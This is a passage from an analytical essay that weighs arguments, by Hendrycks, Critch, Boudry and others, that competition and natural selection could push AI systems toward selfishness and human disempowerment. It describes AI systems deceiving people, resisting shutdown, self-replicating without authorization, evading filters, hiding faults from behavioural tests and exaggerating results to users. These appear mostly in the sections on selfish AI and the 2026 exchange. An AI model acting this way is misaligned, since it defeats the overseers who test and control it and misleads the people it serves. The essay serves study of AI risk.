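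The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a similar trap in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021). In the story, AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and people judge the systems only by results because they no longer understand how they work. People could still shut everything down, but no country could do so alone without accepting "military irrelevance". Christiano assumes rather than argues that AI works well enough for countries to need it to keep up. He also makes controlling AI somewhat harder in the story than he expects it to be. He thinks the story would be much less frightening if change came more slowly, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

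In peacetime, states are under less competitive pressure than most firms. Citizens can't easily switch to another government, and a state can stay badly run for generations. North Korea has survived for more than 70 years next to a far richer South Korea, with help from China and, later, nuclear weapons. A ministry can therefore keep requiring human signatures without going out of business, though this may make it slow and annoying to deal with.

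Keeping a person in the process doesn't guarantee human control either. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes two versions of an accidental war that kills everyone. In one, a country's warning system malfunctions and retaliates automatically. In the other, it reports a false attack to people who have orders to retaliate, and they do. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a false warning of American missiles and judged it a mistake, although, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, protocol required him to treat the attack as real. Petrov was useful because he was willing to disagree with the machine, and an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen adds little more than a delay.

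### Why flying got safer

Competition can also improve safety. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Passengers care strongly about not crashing, and regulators set standards that every airline has to meet. Failures can also be very expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

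Nuclear power has a similar history. Boudry and Friederich argue that it became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste. Early critics had predicted that competing companies would rush to build cheap reactors and neglect safety, but some analysts now think the safety rules are too strict.

Hendrycks and colleagues give examples in which competition made products less safe. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, developed the Pinto in only 25 months and put the gas tank where it could explode in a rear collision. Their other example comes from aviation, an industry that Boudry and Friederich present as a success. Boeing rushed out an updated airliner to compete with Airbus, without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people.

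These examples are compatible, since an industry can get safer over decades and still have terrible lapses. Aviation recovers partly because everybody can see a plane crash, investigators can usually find out why it happened, and courts can assign blame. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a reactor losing its coolant, whereas general-purpose AI can go wrong in a huge number of ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand the inner workings of AI systems.

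Another difference is that airlines compete on safety because passengers want it, while few people buying a dishwasher know or care whether a human approved the order for its parts. The history of aviation is therefore good evidence that competition needn't make AI products dangerous to the people who buy them, but weaker evidence that customers will pay to keep humans in charge. Pilots are a better precedent for keeping humans in charge. Airliners can fly themselves for most of a trip, but regulators insist on two pilots in the cockpit. Every airline has to pay for them, so none falls behind.

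### How much control people have handed over

Software firms may already have much to gain from dropping human review, because AI writes code much faster than anyone can read it. But evidence from 2026 suggests that many firms still have people review code. Demirer and colleagues found that AI tools increased the amount of code far more than the number of software releases, and they attributed the difference to human bottlenecks. Having people check and approve code is one of the most obvious bottlenecks, and dropping review would have removed it. Firms that kept review may think the checks are still worth the delay, or they may just be slow to change.

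There is plenty of evidence that AI companies are hurrying. Hendrycks and colleagues quote an internal email in which a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later. They also describe how OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Employees who cared about safety later left to found Anthropic, which also came to accept the "necessity of commercialization." Human executives made every one of these choices, so they are signs that competition affects what people decide, not that people have stopped deciding.

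Hendrycks and colleagues rely on three military cases from 2020 and 2021. An AI pilot beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5-0 in simulated dogfights. In Libya, a drone operating without human oversight probably attacked retreating troops. Israel used a swarm of AI-guided drones in combat. The dogfights are evidence of an advantage over human pilots, though conditions are easier for software in a simulator than on a battlefield. The other two cases suggest that some armed forces will let machines choose targets, but they don't show how common the practice has become since. None of the three involves AI deciding whether to start a war.

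### The production web

In the same 2021 essay, Critch describes how competition between firms could end in human extinction with no single person or AI system to blame. In the story, software that helps managers turns out to be able to do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. They replace their remaining workers, giving them generous severance pay, and form what Critch calls a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.

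At first this looks wonderful, because people get excellent goods at very low prices. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and because consumers benefit, nobody can prove harm under antitrust law that focuses on consumer welfare. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them happy. By the time everyone realizes that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

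Critch tells the story several times, with different details but the same ending. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to avoid being left behind. In another, some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, who will get there whoever is in front. If he is right, fixing or closing one company wouldn't help much, because another would take its place. He suggests reducing the competitive pressure itself, but acknowledges that competition has sometimes improved safety standards.

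One reviewer, who greatly admired the essay, objected that it assumes too much efficiency. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against automation. The saw blade plants support this objection. But it casts more doubt on how quickly firms in the story automate than on the trend toward automation, since Critch's argument doesn't require every firm to automate within a few years. Another reviewer called the essay a distraction, arguing that the biggest dangers come from AI systems with aims of their own.

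The story's ending also depends on an assumption that has little to do with competition. Critch stipulates that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, which nobody chose and which turn out to be bad for people. If the AI managers did what shareholders wanted, the production web would make its shareholders very rich, and they could tell it to preserve the drinking water. The shareholders might still treat everyone else badly, but that harm would come from what the shareholders wanted.

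If the pressure to automate is as strong as Hendrycks and Critch believe, humans will lose control of many decisions. This could happen without AI systems having aims of their own, as it did in the flash crash, when nobody controlled the stock market for several minutes. Whether advanced AI systems would acquire harmful aims depends on how companies train them and, according to Hendrycks, on natural selection among the systems. The pressure to automate would make harmful aims more dangerous if they arose, because fewer people would be able to notice and intervene.

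### Agreements to limit the race

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that if an existential catastrophe happens, the most likely reason will be that rivals didn't agree to stop racing. Whether rivals can coordinate depends on what each would do if it trusted the others.

The leaders who face a 10% chance of losing control of automated weapons expect to lose the war if they hold back, but only because they expect the enemy to automate. If both sides automate, neither gains much on the other, and the chance that at least one of them loses control is 19%, assuming the risks are independent. If both hold back, they are just as evenly matched and avoid that risk. A leader who was sure the enemy would hold back would be automating only to get ahead, and many leaders wouldn't risk catastrophe for that. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side will hold back if it is sure that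 the other will.

If leaders instead put the risk of losing control at 0.1%, they may want to automate whether or not the enemy does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust isn't enough and an agreement not to automate needs penalties for cheating. Leaders who underestimate the risk are therefore harder to restrain by agreement, as well as more reckless.

States have restrained themselves before. Hendrycks and colleagues count 15 countries that developed biological weapons in the twentieth century, and describe them as now taboo, though some states still have programs. But a plague is hard to aim and can spread back to the country that released it, so states may not have given up much. Inspectors would also find human approval difficult to check. According to Boudry and Friederich, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons can concentrate on a few critical steps, such as enriching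 uranium. Dropping human approval requires no comparable facility, since an officer may only have to click "approve" without reading.

The main current attempt at coordination in the United States is an accord that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

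The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when officials met the companies. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by December 31, 2026. By the same day, the companies are to announce a process for keeping models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by then. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines.

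The accord is some progress, because all six companies have made the same promises and none falls behind the other five by keeping them. But it is evidence only that rivals can agree on cheap precautions, which few people doubted. Auditors and committees cost very little next to what these companies spend on AI, and none of the published commitments requires a company to delay a model or keep a person in charge of any decision.

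AI companies seem less willing to give up time than money. In June 2026 Trump signed an order giving the government 30 days to review powerful AI models, down from 90 in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* cites an industry adviser who says Trump put off signing the stricter draft after the industry pushed back. A delay for every American developer wouldn't have changed which of them was ahead, so the objectors may have been worried about Chinese competitors or just wanted to sell their models sooner.

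No Chinese company has signed the accord, so it doesn't reduce an American company's fear of losing to a Chinese competitor. The accord covers companies that develop AI or make chips for it, but most of the pressure that Hendrycks and Critch describe falls on companies that use AI. For example, the accord won't prevent the dishwasher maker from dropping its checks on its AI system's orders.

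## What natural selection requires and which population it acts on

Suppose several AI systems can approve a dishwasher maker's orders without human review, and the most reckless one saves firms the most money. It will probably spread while the others decline. Writers on AI risk often call this natural selection, and they are right. But this selection only changes which AI systems there are, and whether it also harms people is a separate question.

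### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Hendrycks and his critics Boudry and Friederich all base their arguments on them.

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Heredity: descendants tend to resemble the individuals they came from.
3. Differences in fitness: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.

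Nothing here requires DNA, or even life. Hendrycks applies the conditions to musical genres, political parties and car designs.

Any of these three conditions can fail. Most computer viruses copy themselves without changing, as Boudry and Friederich point out, so there are no new variants for selection to favor. If engineers designed every AI system from scratch, there would be no heredity. Hendrycks replies that even when developers train a system from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before. And if every system ran on the same number of servers however well it performed, there would be no differences in fitness.

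AI systems don't have to copy themselves, because people can do the copying, as breeders do with dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this a "breeder" scenario in *Evolvable AI* (2026). In their "ecosystem" scenario, people no longer control which systems reproduce, and selection comes from the open environment. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) notes that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They describe this copying as "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it makes the ecosystem scenario possible.

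AI systems probably meet Lewontin's conditions today. But Boudry and Friederich argue that the conditions are a bare minimum, which populations can meet more or less fully. In a textbook case of natural selection, offspring inherit everything from one or two parents and differ from them only slightly. AI developers borrow ideas from one another all the time, and they can replace a system with a very different one that they designed. Selection could therefore be real and still explain only a little of how AI changes. The Price equation can be used to measure how much of the change is due to selection.

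### The Price equation

The equation, named after George Price, who published it in 1970, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that, with slightly simpler symbols, looks like this:

Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + Σ s(z′ − z)

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A variant's fitness, f, is the number of copies each individual leaves, and f̄ is the average fitness.

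The first term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies than average, and negative if they leave fewer.

The second term covers changes between parents and offspring. For each variant, z′ is the average trait among its offspring, so z′ − z is zero if the offspring are just like their parents. The equation weights each difference by s, the variant's share of all offspring, and adds them up.

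In a hypothetical population of 100 AI copies, 20 are reckless and 80 are cautious. If z is 1 for a reckless copy and 0 for a cautious one, its mean, z̄, is the reckless share, 20%. Each reckless copy leaves 1.5 copies on average, and each cautious one leaves 1.0. If users instead punish recklessness by canceling their subscriptions, each reckless copy leaves only 0.5.

| | At the start | Reckless rate 1.5 | Reckless rate 0.5 |
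|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless copies | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Cautious copies | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Reckless share | 20% | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| Change in the number of humans | – | None | None |

In the first case, average fitness is 1.1, so the relative fitness of a reckless copy is 1.5/1.1, or about 1.364. The average of relative fitness times z is 0.2 × 1.364 = 0.273. Subtracting the product of their separate averages, 1 × 0.2, gives a covariance of 0.073, so the reckless share rises by 7.3 percentage points. In the second case, the same calculation gives a fall of 8.9 points. The second term of the equation is zero in both cases because every copy is like its parent.

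Now suppose that recklessness leads to more copies, as in the first case, but the developer finds 8 of the 30 new reckless copies and makes them cautious. That leaves 22 reckless copies out of 110, or 20%, the same share as at the start. Selection still adds 7.3 percentage points, and the developer's corrections remove them. So a population that isn't changing may still be under selection, and its developer may have to keep correcting it indefinitely.

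The second term can also make things worse. If a bad update makes all 80 cautious copies reckless, the reckless share jumps to 100% without any selection. The term matters more for AI than for animals because genetic mutations are mostly small and random, whereas Harris expects advanced AI systems to design successors that may have little in common with them. He shows that average fitness can then fall over many generations, for example if each program designs a single successor that is less fit than itself.

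Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare the speeds of different kinds of adaptation. Under pure natural selection, a population adapts only as a well-adapted variant spreads, which can take arbitrarily long if that variant starts out rare. Individuals that learn and pass on what they learned don't have to wait for this, and if learning is effective enough, those that also test several versions of themselves adapt faster still. But if they test against the wrong standard, more testing only leads them to the wrong behavior sooner. Some of the worst changes in AI might therefore have little to do with natural selection.

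### Three claims about AI and human numbers

The example leaves out the total number of AI copies as well as the number of humans. If each reckless copy left 0.9 copies and each cautious one left 0.6, there would be 18 reckless and 48 cautious copies in the next generation. The reckless share would again be 27.3%, but the population would have shrunk from 100 to 66. Selection depends only on how fast variants spread relative to one another. So there are three claims to keep apart:

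1. Some AI variants spread faster than others.
2. AI systems become more numerous than humans.
3. AI systems cause humans to decline.

Only the first is natural selection among AI systems, and the other two don't follow from it.

The second claim depends on how one counts AI systems. OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026, which could count as 10,000 AI systems or as one. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by defining an individual AI as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model. By this definition, AI will outnumber humans if people build enough data centers. Being outnumbered is not in itself a reason to worry, since chickens outnumber people by about three to one without threatening them.

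The third claim needs a causal route from more AI to fewer people. Lo and Zhao show where such a route has to enter the mathematics. In their model, humans and AI are two populations, each with its own growth rate. With simpler letters than theirs, the human growth rate is

g + E[qb − (1 − q)h]

Without AI, the human population would grow at rate g. E measures how strongly AI affects people and increases as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans. A fraction q of AI activity gives people benefit b, and the rest does them harm h.

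Suppose g is 0.1 per human generation, b is 0.2, h is 0.3, and E approaches 1 as AI becomes very abundant. If no AI activity helps people, human growth approaches 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, so the population eventually shrinks by about 18% a generation toward extinction. If 40% of the activity helps people, growth approaches zero, and a larger share keeps it positive. But if h is only 0.05, the human population keeps growing even if no AI activity helps people and AI outnumbers them a million to one.

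So the result depends heavily on h, which Lo and Zhao assume. They say they don't model how AI would do the harm. This is reasonable in a paper about what follows if AI is harmful, but the model is therefore no evidence that AI will reduce human numbers. An argument for the third claim needs a mechanism, such as AI systems taking land that people need or starting a war.

In the model, AI systems that can't recover from failures without human help also can't drive the human population to zero. As people became scarcer, fewer would be left to restart failed systems, so the AI population would shrink too and do less harm. This protection disappears if AI systems learn to repair themselves well enough to outgrow humans without help. Natural selection might still favor AI that is somewhat helpful to people, but not helpful enough for people to survive.

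### Hendrycks's comparison of humans and AI

Besides discussing selection among AI systems, Hendrycks compares their fitness with that of humans and concludes that AI systems will be both more capable and more "fit" than humans. A caption in the same passage describes automation as "an indicator of natural selection favoring AIs over humans".

He defines an AI system's fitness as the degree to which it propagates, but most of the advantages he lists are in ability. Computer chips work at least a million times faster than neurons, and AI systems could read every book on a subject and cooperate in enormous groups. Only his last advantage, that AI systems can adapt and copy themselves quickly, is directly about propagation.

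Doing a task better can affect fitness, but it isn't the same as fitness. A brilliant surgeon with no children has a biological fitness of zero. Hendrycks retells the legend of John Henry, a railroad worker who beat a steam-powered drill in a contest and then died of the strain. Henry outperformed the machine, but steam drills soon became much more common. Performance and fitness are more closely linked for AI systems, because people copy the systems that do good work, but the link still depends on what people decide to copy. Harris therefore defines a program's fitness as the amount of computing power that people allocate to its descendants.

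Human and AI fitness are hard to measure on the same scale. Biologists usually count a person's surviving offspring, and there is no obvious way to convert the possible measures for AI into offspring. One could count copies of a system or measure its computing power, but these can give different results. If a company replaces a thousand small copies with one big model on the same servers, the number of copies falls by 99.9% and the computing power doesn't change. Another option is to measure how long a system lasts. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that selection can act on things that never reproduce. If fitness is how long a system lasts, a program that a bank has kept running for 40 years is very fit.

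Hendrycks has a good reply, that the Price equation doesn't mention biology and works for any population we define. He usually thinks of selection as acting on information, so we could define the population as everything that carries the skill of translating German manuals. Suppose there are 80 human translators and 20 AI copies. Over a generation, the humans train 60 successors and the AI copies increase to 40. The AI share doubles from 20% to 40%. As carriers of the skill, the humans have a fitness of 60/80, or 0.75, and the AI copies have a fitness of 40/20, or 2.

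This is a legitimate use of the equation, and all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Human translators differ from AI systems, each kind passes on the skill in its own way, and one kind spreads faster. If "humans" in the caption means humans as translators, automation is a sign of natural selection favoring AI over them.

But nobody has died or had fewer children. The 20 people who would have become translators are perhaps nurses instead. The human fitness of 0.75 is the fitness of a population of translators, not of human beings. Hendrycks comes close to confusing the two in another caption, where he writes that AI agents "can bring humanity's fitness to zero". If he means that no people would be left, he is making the third claim, which needs further argument however much work is automated.

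The freedom to define any population also makes the result less impressive. We could put people and chickens in one population, and the equation would show selection favoring chickens in any period when their numbers grew faster than ours. The calculation would be correct, but it would give us no reason to fear chickens. Hendrycks also gives stricter conditions, from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which require the trait to help cause the difference in fitness. The chicken example still meets this requirement, since people breed chickens because they are chickens.

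A joint population is informative when its members compete for something limited, so that more of one kind means less room for the other. Translators and AI systems compete for a limited demand for translated manuals, at least in the short run. It is much less clear whether people and AI systems compete for something limited that both need to survive. If they compete for the same land and energy, and there isn't enough for both, treating them as one population would make sense. But then the shortage would be the reason to expect humans to decline, and one could explain that decline without mentioning natural selection.

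This doesn't refute Hendrycks's main argument, which is about the character of the AI systems that spread. If selection makes AI systems selfish, they may harm people whatever we call their competition with humans. But the phrase "natural selection favors AIs over humans" wrongly suggests that Darwin's theory itself predicts our replacement.

### Humans and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey and Hochberg, in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), suggest that humans and AI could merge into one individual rather than remain separate, and that selection would then act on that individual as a whole.

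Mergers like this have happened before. The ancestors of our cells arose when two kinds of microbe joined together, and one of them became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2026) explains that after such a merger, the parts can replicate only within the whole, and fitness belongs to the whole.

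For natural selection to act on humans and AI as a unit, the combination itself would have to vary, reproduce and pass on its traits, as Rainey (2026) explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. Heavy dependence on AI isn't enough. Current language models don't meet this requirement because developers retrain and update them, so they last and improve without having offspring, though they may influence which people do well. Rainey describes two ways AI could come closer to meeting it. AI systems might reproduce on their own and then become tied to humans, as in a symbiosis, or families might pass AI systems on to their children.

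Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already argued that the second way would be technically easy, because it only requires transferring algorithms from the parents' devices to the child's. Suppose 20 couples have an AI assistant that encourages them to have three children, 80 couples have one that encourages two, and every child gets a version of the parents' assistant. The assistant that encourages three children then goes to 60 of the 220 children, or 27.3%, up from 20% of couples. The percentages are the same as for the reckless copies, but here the number of people rises along with the number of assistants.

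Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 generations of AI go by in one human generation, so an assistant given to a newborn would be out of date before the child could read. Parents would have to hand down something that survives upgrades, such as the data an assistant has collected about the family.

Companies could meet the requirements for natural selection sooner. Rainey notes that businesses vary and compete but don't normally reproduce. If the dishwasher maker's AI system held all of the company's routines and training methods, the owners could copy the system to a new country, hire local staff and have a second company much like the first. Competition would favor the combinations that copied themselves most reliably, and staff would keep their jobs if they went along with the system. There is reason to doubt this. People have long compared societies to organisms, and *Major transitions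 in sociocultural evolution* (2025) argues that human societies may have gone through major transitions without ever becoming individuals in the evolutionary sense.

Rainey admits that the idea is speculative. If the merger did happen, one combination of people and AI would compete with another, so AI could no longer outcompete humans in this contest, any more than a cell's nucleus can outcompete its mitochondria. But Rainey warns that nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the partner who started the merger ends up in charge, and that humans could become like the mitochondria, which lost most of their genes and came under the control of the nucleus. A typical human cell contains hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, and humanity could likewise be disempowered while its numbers grew.

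## The argument that selection will make AI systems selfish

Most of Hendrycks's 2023 paper is about the character of the AI systems that will spread. Hendrycks argues from two premises to a conclusion:

1. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior.
3. So the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

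A careful developer could build an altruistic AI system, but Hendrycks expects other developers to build less altruistic systems that outcompete it. In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) goes further and calls some amount of misalignment inevitable.

He uses "selfish" roughly as biologists do, for behavior that helps spread the agent's own information, often at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats both and becomes the fluke's next host. Male lions kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. An AI system could be selfish in this sense without intending anything, just as these animals don't intend to spread their genes.

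The AI system that took the translator's clients was already selfish by this definition, so the conclusion could be true without being very alarming. Hendrycks worries about a narrower set of traits that he thinks will help AI systems spread, such as deceiving people, seeking power and resisting shutdown.

He illustrates how such traits could win by comparing two instructions a company might give its AI system, "don't break the law" and "don't get caught breaking the law". A system with the looser instruction has every option the stricter system has, plus some illegal ones, so it should do at least as well for the company.

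Suppose a dishwasher maker could save $10,000 by faking a safety test, with a 5% chance of being caught and fined $100,000. The expected fine is $5,000, so an AI system willing to break the law would gain the company $5,000 on average by faking the test. If the fine were $300,000, faking the test would lose $5,000 on average, so that system would do the test properly, as a law-abiding system would. It would then have no advantage, and it would do worse if it underestimated the chance of being caught. So how much selection favors lawbreaking depends on how well governments enforce the law.

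### From rival firms to rival AI systems

Hendrycks writes in a single sentence that companies and governments will adopt the most effective AI agents to beat their rivals, and that these agents will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking. The sentence starts with competition among organizations and ends with competition among AI variants, which the selfish ones are winning.

The argument works only if the AI system that helps a firm most is also selfish. In the safety test example, the AI system cheats the dishwasher maker's customers, and the maker benefits. A different system might cheat the maker itself, for instance by exaggerating how much money it saves the firm so that the firm renews its subscription. If the law is weak, competition between firms favors the system that cheats customers. But it works against the system that cheats its own user, because a firm that pays for imaginary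 savings will lose business to one that gets real savings.

Hendrycks has a reason to expect both. He points out that a product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful. If neither the dishwasher maker nor its competitors can tell the difference, the exaggerating system may do very well. The bridging premise is therefore more plausible for work that buyers find hard to check.

In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks had reached such an extreme conclusion without a formal model, when biology and economics have so many. Cowen wanted a model that assumes people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on, and that few people want a ruthless assistant. It would also assume that people can give AI systems incentives to do good work, as employers do with employees.

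Researchers, including Harris, have since built models with an assumption similar to his about pleasing people. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), human rewards determine which lineages of an AI agent leave copies. In one example, an assistant can either send a document or withhold it. All the copies in a generation face the same situation, and a lineage dies out if all its copies choose the unrewarded action.

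Suppose people reward sending in 90% of generations and withholding in the other 10%, at random, and only copies that choose the rewarded action leave any copies. A lineage that always sends will do well for a while and then vanish the first time people reward withholding. If a fraction f of a lineage's copies send, its long-run growth rate depends on

0.9 log f + 0.1 log(1 − f)

This is highest when f is 0.9, so selection favors a lineage in which one copy in ten withholds the document. That is fine if people had a good reason to want the document withheld 10% of the time. But if they rewarded withholding by mistake, selection has preserved a population that withholds the document when it shouldn't. Cowen is probably right that AI will evolve to please us, but we are sometimes pleased by things that aren't good for us.

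### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich grant that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but deny that this makes selfish AI likely. They use a scale from Godfrey-Smith, on which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In the most Darwinian cases, small changes don't cause wild jumps in fitness, and success depends more on an individual's own traits than on luck. Slime molds are a less Darwinian case because they have no clear division between reproductive cells and other cells. Empires are even less Darwinian, because some grow faster than others but they don't clearly have offspring.

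AI scores low on this scale, partly because developers borrow so much from one another. This borrowing may matter less than Boudry and Friederich suggest. Bacteria often become resistant to antibiotics by picking up genes from unrelated bacteria, which is quicker than waiting for the right mutation. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, an AI system might similarly find code that helps it replicate and add the code to itself.

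Boudry and Friederich care most about who does the selecting. Biologists usually count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Dogs are a better example, because people have killed dogs that attacked humans, or at least stopped them from breeding. Over many generations, this has produced some very gentle dogs. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and it favored the opposite of selfishness.

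Developers and customers control which AI systems spread, so Boudry and Friederich consider current AI domesticated. They don't mean that it is safe. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selected AI systems for killing efficiently would have domesticated but very dangerous machines.

Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. His claim that natural selection may dominate AI development is plausible because it counts selection by developers and customers as natural. But his claim that natural selection produces selfishness relies on animals like lions and liver flukes, whose reproduction nobody controls. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference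 doesn't affect whether selection is happening, but they argue that it strongly affects which traits selection favors.

I find no way around this criticism for the argument as Hendrycks states it.

He could repair the argument by showing that human buyers, under pressure from their competitors, select for selfish traits. His example of the two instructions is a start. But the lions would then be irrelevant, and the argument would depend on what buyers want and how well they can check what they get.

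An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so hiding it can't explain where the selfishness came from. They also doubt that selfishness could build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

They agree with Hendrycks that selection could produce AI systems that seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Such systems would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild.

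### The 2026 exchange

Müller and colleagues took up the argument in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their "breeder" scenario corresponds to domestication and their "ecosystem" scenario to going feral, and they think AI development is moving from the first toward the second. Boudry replied in the same journal with a short version of his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and the long version goes through their evidence.

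Some of that evidence comes from Tierra, a computer environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody chooses what the programs evolve into, but they have evolved parasites, parasites of those parasites, and forms of deception. This is good evidence that selfishness evolves in software when nobody controls reproduction, but we can learn little from it about whether people will lose that control, since Tierra's programs run in a sealed environment.

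Müller and colleagues consider the Darwin Gödel Machine a step closer to an ecosystem. It picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is better. Some improvements make the agents better at improving themselves. But as Boudry points out, people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring, so this is still breeding.

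A more serious disagreement is about what people breed AI for. Farmers have bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, and neither trait helps an animal escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that breeding AI for intelligence will make it better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far stronger than any human without becoming harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose chess moves, while a general-purpose agent with access to a company's servers has many more ways to cause trouble. Still, Boudry is right that an AI's ability to escape doesn't explain why it would try.

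Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge of breeding AI. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and some users will select for addictive chatbots or for systems that evade filters. Boudry replies that dogs had thousands of breeders too, and that AI systems are less likely to all end up with the same bad trait if their breeders have different aims. An addictive chatbot would do harm the way cigarettes do, because a company wanted the profits.

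Whether to blame evolution or a company matters for catastrophic risk, even if not to the chatbot's victims, because human purposes usually limit the harm. A scammer wants an AI system to empty bank accounts, but he doesn't want it to destroy the banking system, because he needs that system to spend the money.

If AI did go feral, trying to stamp it out could make the problem worse. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues expect any imperfect control of AI to select for systems that can get around it. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe. Defenders have fought computer viruses for decades without either side winning permanently, and he thinks obedient AI systems could help hunt down the feral ones.

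In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argued that even breeding could go badly wrong, because people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior and could miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders have always worked this way. For thousands of years they chose dogs by looks and behavior and knew nothing about genes.

But unlike a dog breeder, an AI developer can sell a million copies of the same system. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then use it a billion times, they can expect about a thousand catastrophic failures.

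Selecting by behavior also changes which faults are left. Suppose 10 of 100 AI variants have an obvious fault and another 10 have a hidden one, and a test catches 90% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the hidden ones. The test halves the number of faulty variants, but nine of the ten that remain have hidden faults. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a similar process, in which beliefs have both a test score and a true value. In this model, repeated testing can spread deceptive beliefs through the whole population. This can happen even if no AI system is selfish at the start, so the objection that the argument is circular doesn't apply.

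The two sides are closer on policy than on theory. The institute's summary calls for centralized and complete human control of AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't yet apply the distinction between breeding and ecosystems, because nobody has specified how to measure when a system is becoming too evolvable.

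### Does AI have interests?

Boudry's most ambitious claim is that AI systems have no interests for selection to serve. A moth with deceptive markings doesn't know it is deceiving birds, but the genes for those markings become more common when birds leave the moth alone. In this thin sense, the genes have an interest in the deception. Boudry says a language model has no such interest. It can produce deceptive text because it learned from human writing, but its future doesn't depend on whether anyone believes the text.

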